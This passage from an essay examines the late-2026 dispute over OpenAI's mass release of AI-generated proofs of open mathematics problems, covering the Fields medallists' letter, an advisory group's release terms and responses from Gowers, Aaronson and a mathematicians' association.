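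On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a letter about AI companies. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. Tao posted the letter on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He wrote that it came out of a week of discussions, and regretted that this left no time to consult more people. By 18 September the letter had over 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

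On 21 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but it did not publish the solutions. A doctoral student who had spent three years on a problem would already have faced the ordinary risk that a rival would solve it first. After the announcement, she would also have had to wonder whether OpenAI had already solved it, with no way to find out. The announcement would have made her worse off before she had anything to accept or decline, much like the offers that Velleman thought harmful.

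OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians instead created an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine unpaid members will advise any AI company whose models matter to mathematics, but they have no power over what a company does. One member, Martin Hairer, had signed the letter, while another, Timothy Gowers, had publicly explained why he would not.

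The group asked mathematicians how OpenAI should release its results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems.

### What the numbers are shares of

In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release within four days. Most of the figures below are theirs, and the counts marked "about" are calculated from their percentages.

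| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 | |
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% of the problems given |
| Fully solved, according to OpenAI | about 234 | 63% of the 372, or 6% of the problems given |
| Solved only in special cases | about 100 | 27% of the 372 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 42% of the 372 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% of the 372 |
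| Results published with their prompts | 10 | 3% of the 372 |
| Papers withdrawn within a day | 3 | 0.4% of the 722 papers |

The choice of denominator matters because a reader who hears that the model "solved 63%" may think it solves most of the problems it tries, when it fully solved about one in 17. OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate, presumably on a different set of problems. Even 6% is extraordinary for problems that specialists had failed to solve. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the results among the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models.

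Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026) reported the first corrections. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research at this level. These counts were early, as readers had hardly started on most of the papers. OpenAI had warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues", in a note quoted by *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release. But Buzzard later found that about 38 of the Lean proofs did not state their paper's main theorem.

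Some results narrow a question without settling it. One is a proof that five colours are not enough to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have long known that seven are enough, so the minimum is now known to be six or seven. Another, in a 199-page paper, is a proof that the function in the Riemann hypothesis has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to rule them out.

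The release also includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for most of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, includes what she texted him on the night of the release. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and its central construction struck her as "some alien craziness". She had to ask GPT-6 Astra for a clear statement of one important step, which it pieced together from claims throughout the paper.

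### Problems as a means to understanding

The 25 medallists object to how companies use mathematical problems, but they do not want mathematicians to refuse AI, which they accept could speed up genuine mathematical study. Companies use open problems as benchmarks to show what their models can do, whereas the medallists argue that, for mathematicians, solving a problem is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

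The medallists' argument relies on how mathematics used to work. Nobody could solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had found some. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. When a model goes straight for the solution, the solution may no longer be a sign of new ideas, just as exam marks stop measuring knowledge once somebody sells the answers. Companies also tend to rush to announce solutions without properly explaining them or crediting earlier work. The medallists also think an idea becomes a living part of mathematics only if mathematicians take it up and pass it on.

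Moshkovitz's experience supports much of this. If a colleague had proved the conjecture, she could have gone to a seminar and asked why it was true.

The medallists also worry that mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground". Supervisors choose many problems mainly to develop a student's skills, and a published solution makes a problem less suitable for that. How serious this is depends on how many problems remain. Many still did in October, when the model had no result for about 91% of the problems it tried. But that could change quickly. Six weeks later, a different company's model settled the Riemann hypothesis.

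Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in *Proofs and Prompts* that the medallists' objections would seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the standards of mathematics have changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs to thousands of pages and is more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks that groups of people could come to understand AI proofs in the same way.

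They may well do so, but they would start with less understanding. Every part of the classification had at least one author who understood it when it appeared, whereas on 7 October, as far as Aaronson could tell, humans understood almost none of OpenAI's proofs. Mathematicians also produced the classification over decades, while OpenAI released its 722 papers in a day.

### Why Gowers did not sign

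In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics is facing a crisis but disagrees about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand things, while others, including Gowers, value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he didn't want to sign a text that could be read as calling his own temperament wrong. He also worried that mathematicians might split into bitter camps.

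He disclosed that OpenAI has given him early access to some models but has never paid him. Language models have also removed one of the main reasons for his Cambridge group to exist, which was trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it.

If Gowers is right about his colleagues, many of them wanted solutions and now have hundreds. I think this probably gives them more reason to complain.

 

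After an AI proves a result, people who wanted to solve the problem can no longer be first, but those who mainly want to understand it can still study the proof, at least once somebody has made it readable.

Gowers also tells a story to support the medallists' point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the case of cubes, which he did not know Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier. He failed, but he discovered a pattern in repeated differences of powers, and when a teacher later covered the subject, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have. The story also shows that people can still learn from a problem that someone else has solved. Professionals are in a different position, though, because universities mostly hire people for being first.

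### Terms for results that nobody understands

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. It then asks companies that already have significant results to release them as soon as possible. The requests are compatible because the first would prevent more such results, while the second limits the harm from those that exist. When a company keeps a solution private, students are left guessing and nobody can learn from it.

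Mathematicians have traditionally expected authors to understand, check and take responsibility for their papers. The group would keep this rule for any AI-assisted paper that some mathematician fully understands. It drew up separate terms for the rest, and says a clear plurality of the 600 people who replied supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and the respondents were self-selected, so this doesn't show what most mathematicians wanted.

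OpenAI said that it had drawn on the recommendations. It followed some of them much more closely than others.

| What the group asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on internal models | Said it would continue |
| Release existing results as soon as possible | Released 372 results a week later |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was still looking at alternatives |
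| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 |
| Report the time and cost of computation | Gave estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro, about three on average |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Reported that it had tried about 4,000 |
| Supply Lean proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete ones for 42% of the 372 and promised more |
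| Write readable papers that credit earlier work | Promised better papers in future releases |
| Fund human understanding, through existing nonprofit bodies | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to follow |

OpenAI met the terms that took little time, such as reporting how many problems it had tried. Its papers were less readable than the group had asked for, but improving them would have delayed the release, and the group had also asked for speed. A few more months might have produced better papers, but would have left students uncertain for longer. OpenAI has less excuse for leaving out the prompts, because it must have had them.

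OpenAI openly rejected the most important request. It argued that it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to build better tools for scientists, and said it is working towards releasing the model.

The request for funding makes sense because explaining a result costs much more than producing it. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computing. Even at $1,000 for each of the 4,000 attempts, the total would have been $4 million. If a researcher needs six months, at a cost of $50,000, to understand one result well enough to teach it, understanding all 372 would cost about $19 million. Without outside money, universities would have to pay to explain papers they did not commission, or leave them unexplained. Foreign donors placed a similar burden on the officials in Ghana who spent most of the year on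 donor visits.

The group wants existing nonprofits to distribute the money, without the group or the companies choosing the projects. This would help with the problem of feeling indebted to a giver. A mathematician paid directly by OpenAI might hesitate to report that one of its proofs was wrong.

Setting terms also has a drawback, because outsiders can mistake it for approval. The group wrote that it did not endorse the testing, yet Aaronson described the release as happening on the recommendation of OpenAI's "advisory group". That is correct about the results that already existed, but readers could easily think the group approved of how they were produced.

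### The call to stop working with OpenAI

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) came closest to outright refusal. AHM (2026) rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics, urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and called the publication of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". This complaint may resemble Mauss's account of the potlatch, in which chiefs also gave away more than their guests could return.

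Many people mocked one sentence, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of unsolicited theorems. The lack of a request is a weak objection, since people seldom ask for gifts and nobody needs permission to prove a theorem.

AHM's better argument, in the same statement, was that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's request that companies stop such testing. A giver who never asks what people want may just be thoughtless, but one who asks and then ignores the answer has shown how little it matters to them. But AHM left out the group's other main request, which OpenAI followed by releasing the results it already had.

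### Aaronson's case against refusal

Aaronson thinks mathematicians should press AI companies hard on how they treat mathematics and, much more importantly, on the pace and safety of AI. But he finds it "totally untenable" to demand that nobody use AI to solve open problems. He gives three reasons, some stronger than others.

Aaronson first objects that the demand serves mathematicians' careers and that the medallists give no argument about the public interest. This is unfair, because they argue that science and technology rest on mathematical tools, which people could develop only because earlier mathematicians understood the ideas behind them. Aaronson accepts a version of this argument. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expects that people who understood the ideas in all 372 would find some. He therefore disagrees with the medallists less than it seems, mostly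 about whether people can come to understand the results after they are released.

His second reason is that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, even a company that people hate. Hardly any mathematician would dispute this. But the profession has also expected anyone who publishes a proof to understand it, and OpenAI did not meet that expectation.

Finally, he argues that nobody could enforce a refusal, because anyone with a subscription to GPT or Claude will soon have the same abilities. When he wrote this, OpenAI had not yet released the model, so it could have stopped by itself. His point became stronger on 23 November, when Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture, which had been open since the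 late 1970s, is that calculating the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than calculating a similar-looking quantity, the determinant. Mathematicians would have had the answer that day even if one of the companies had held back.

An agreement between the two might have held for a while, but outsiders would have found it hard to check, because a company can test problems on an internal model without telling anybody. Once the public has equally capable models, the agreement would also need the cooperation of everyone who might try the problems, including graduate students.

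### Effects so far

It is too early to tell whether the release will drive young mathematicians out of the field. If many leave, mathematics will lose the people who would have spent the next thirty years explaining AI results, and it could become dependent on AI.

The release has already helped some mathematicians. According to Leech and colleagues, somebody posted a paper building on the result about the Riemann zeta function within days, and four other papers in the release cite that result. But the result also shows how quickly such work can lose importance. It excluded zeros from a quarter of the region where they might have been, and on 20 November the proof of the full hypothesis excluded them from all of it except the central line. A mathematician who had planned to spend a year mastering the 199 pages might reasonably have stopped after six weeks. If this happens often, people will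 hesitate to study any AI result until they are fairly sure a better one won't soon replace it.

Moshkovitz had mixed feelings about what had happened. She could take some satisfaction in learning that the conjecture was true, as she had always believed. She could also imagine mathematics being "heavenly" for people with creative ideas if AI helped them check and carry out those ideas. That kind of help, which the release had not given her, leaves people with the part of the work they care about.

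### What refusal can mean once a result is public

Recipients are supposed to be able to refuse a capability gift, but mathematicians could refuse only parts of this one, because nobody can make a solved problem open again. Even a mathematician who doesn't read the Unique Games paper will hear that the conjecture is true, and will then know not to look for a counterexample.

Mathematicians can refuse the method. Moshkovitz suspects there may be a more natural proof that uses a construction called the half-space code, and she can look for it whether or not she uses OpenAI's proof. Chess players do something similar when they play without the programs that could beat them. A new proof would also help others if they could follow it, while a chess game played without a computer mostly benefits the players.

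Universities and journals can refuse to reward anyone for a result that person does not understand. They could give as much credit for explaining a proof as they used to give for finding one. This would not bring back the satisfaction of being first, but it would give young mathematicians a reason to stay in the field.

Mathematicians can also refuse to work for the company offering the results, as AHM proposed. The medallists' argument implies that they have some leverage, because AI results become part of mathematics only if mathematicians are willing to work on them. But AI can increasingly explain the results too, as Moshkovitz found with Astra, and any mathematician who held back would leave the work and the credit to others. Mathematicians could instead boycott the company but still study its papers with public money, which would protect their independence without making the results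 any harder to understand.

The remaining option is to refuse further results before anyone produces them, but that decision belongs to the companies. The advisory group could only ask OpenAI to stop. By Pettit's standard, even the terms OpenAI accepted gave mathematicians little protection, because the company could have ignored them too.

### How far this resembles an offer from an AI system

The model did not offer its results to anyone, so the dispute is about a company's gift of an AI system's work.

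Some of the difficulties would be the same if a system acted for itself. It could still publish hundreds of proofs in a day, and mathematicians would be just as far behind in understanding them, though they could check the formal proofs as they do now. The student with the three-year-old problem would be no better off.

But mathematicians could put pressure on OpenAI because it wanted something from them. It consulted them, promised them money and changed how it released its results, presumably in part because it valued their good opinion. They also knew roughly what OpenAI stood to gain. If an AI system acted on its own behalf, mathematicians would have to guess why it had solved their problems, and they might have nothing it wanted in exchange for the prompts or a readable paper.

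The results were also unusually safe to accept. Anyone who relies on a false theorem may lose months of work, but no patients are put at risk. When readers found errors in three of the papers, OpenAI withdrew those papers within a day, whereas it could not have withdrawn a drug that people had already taken.
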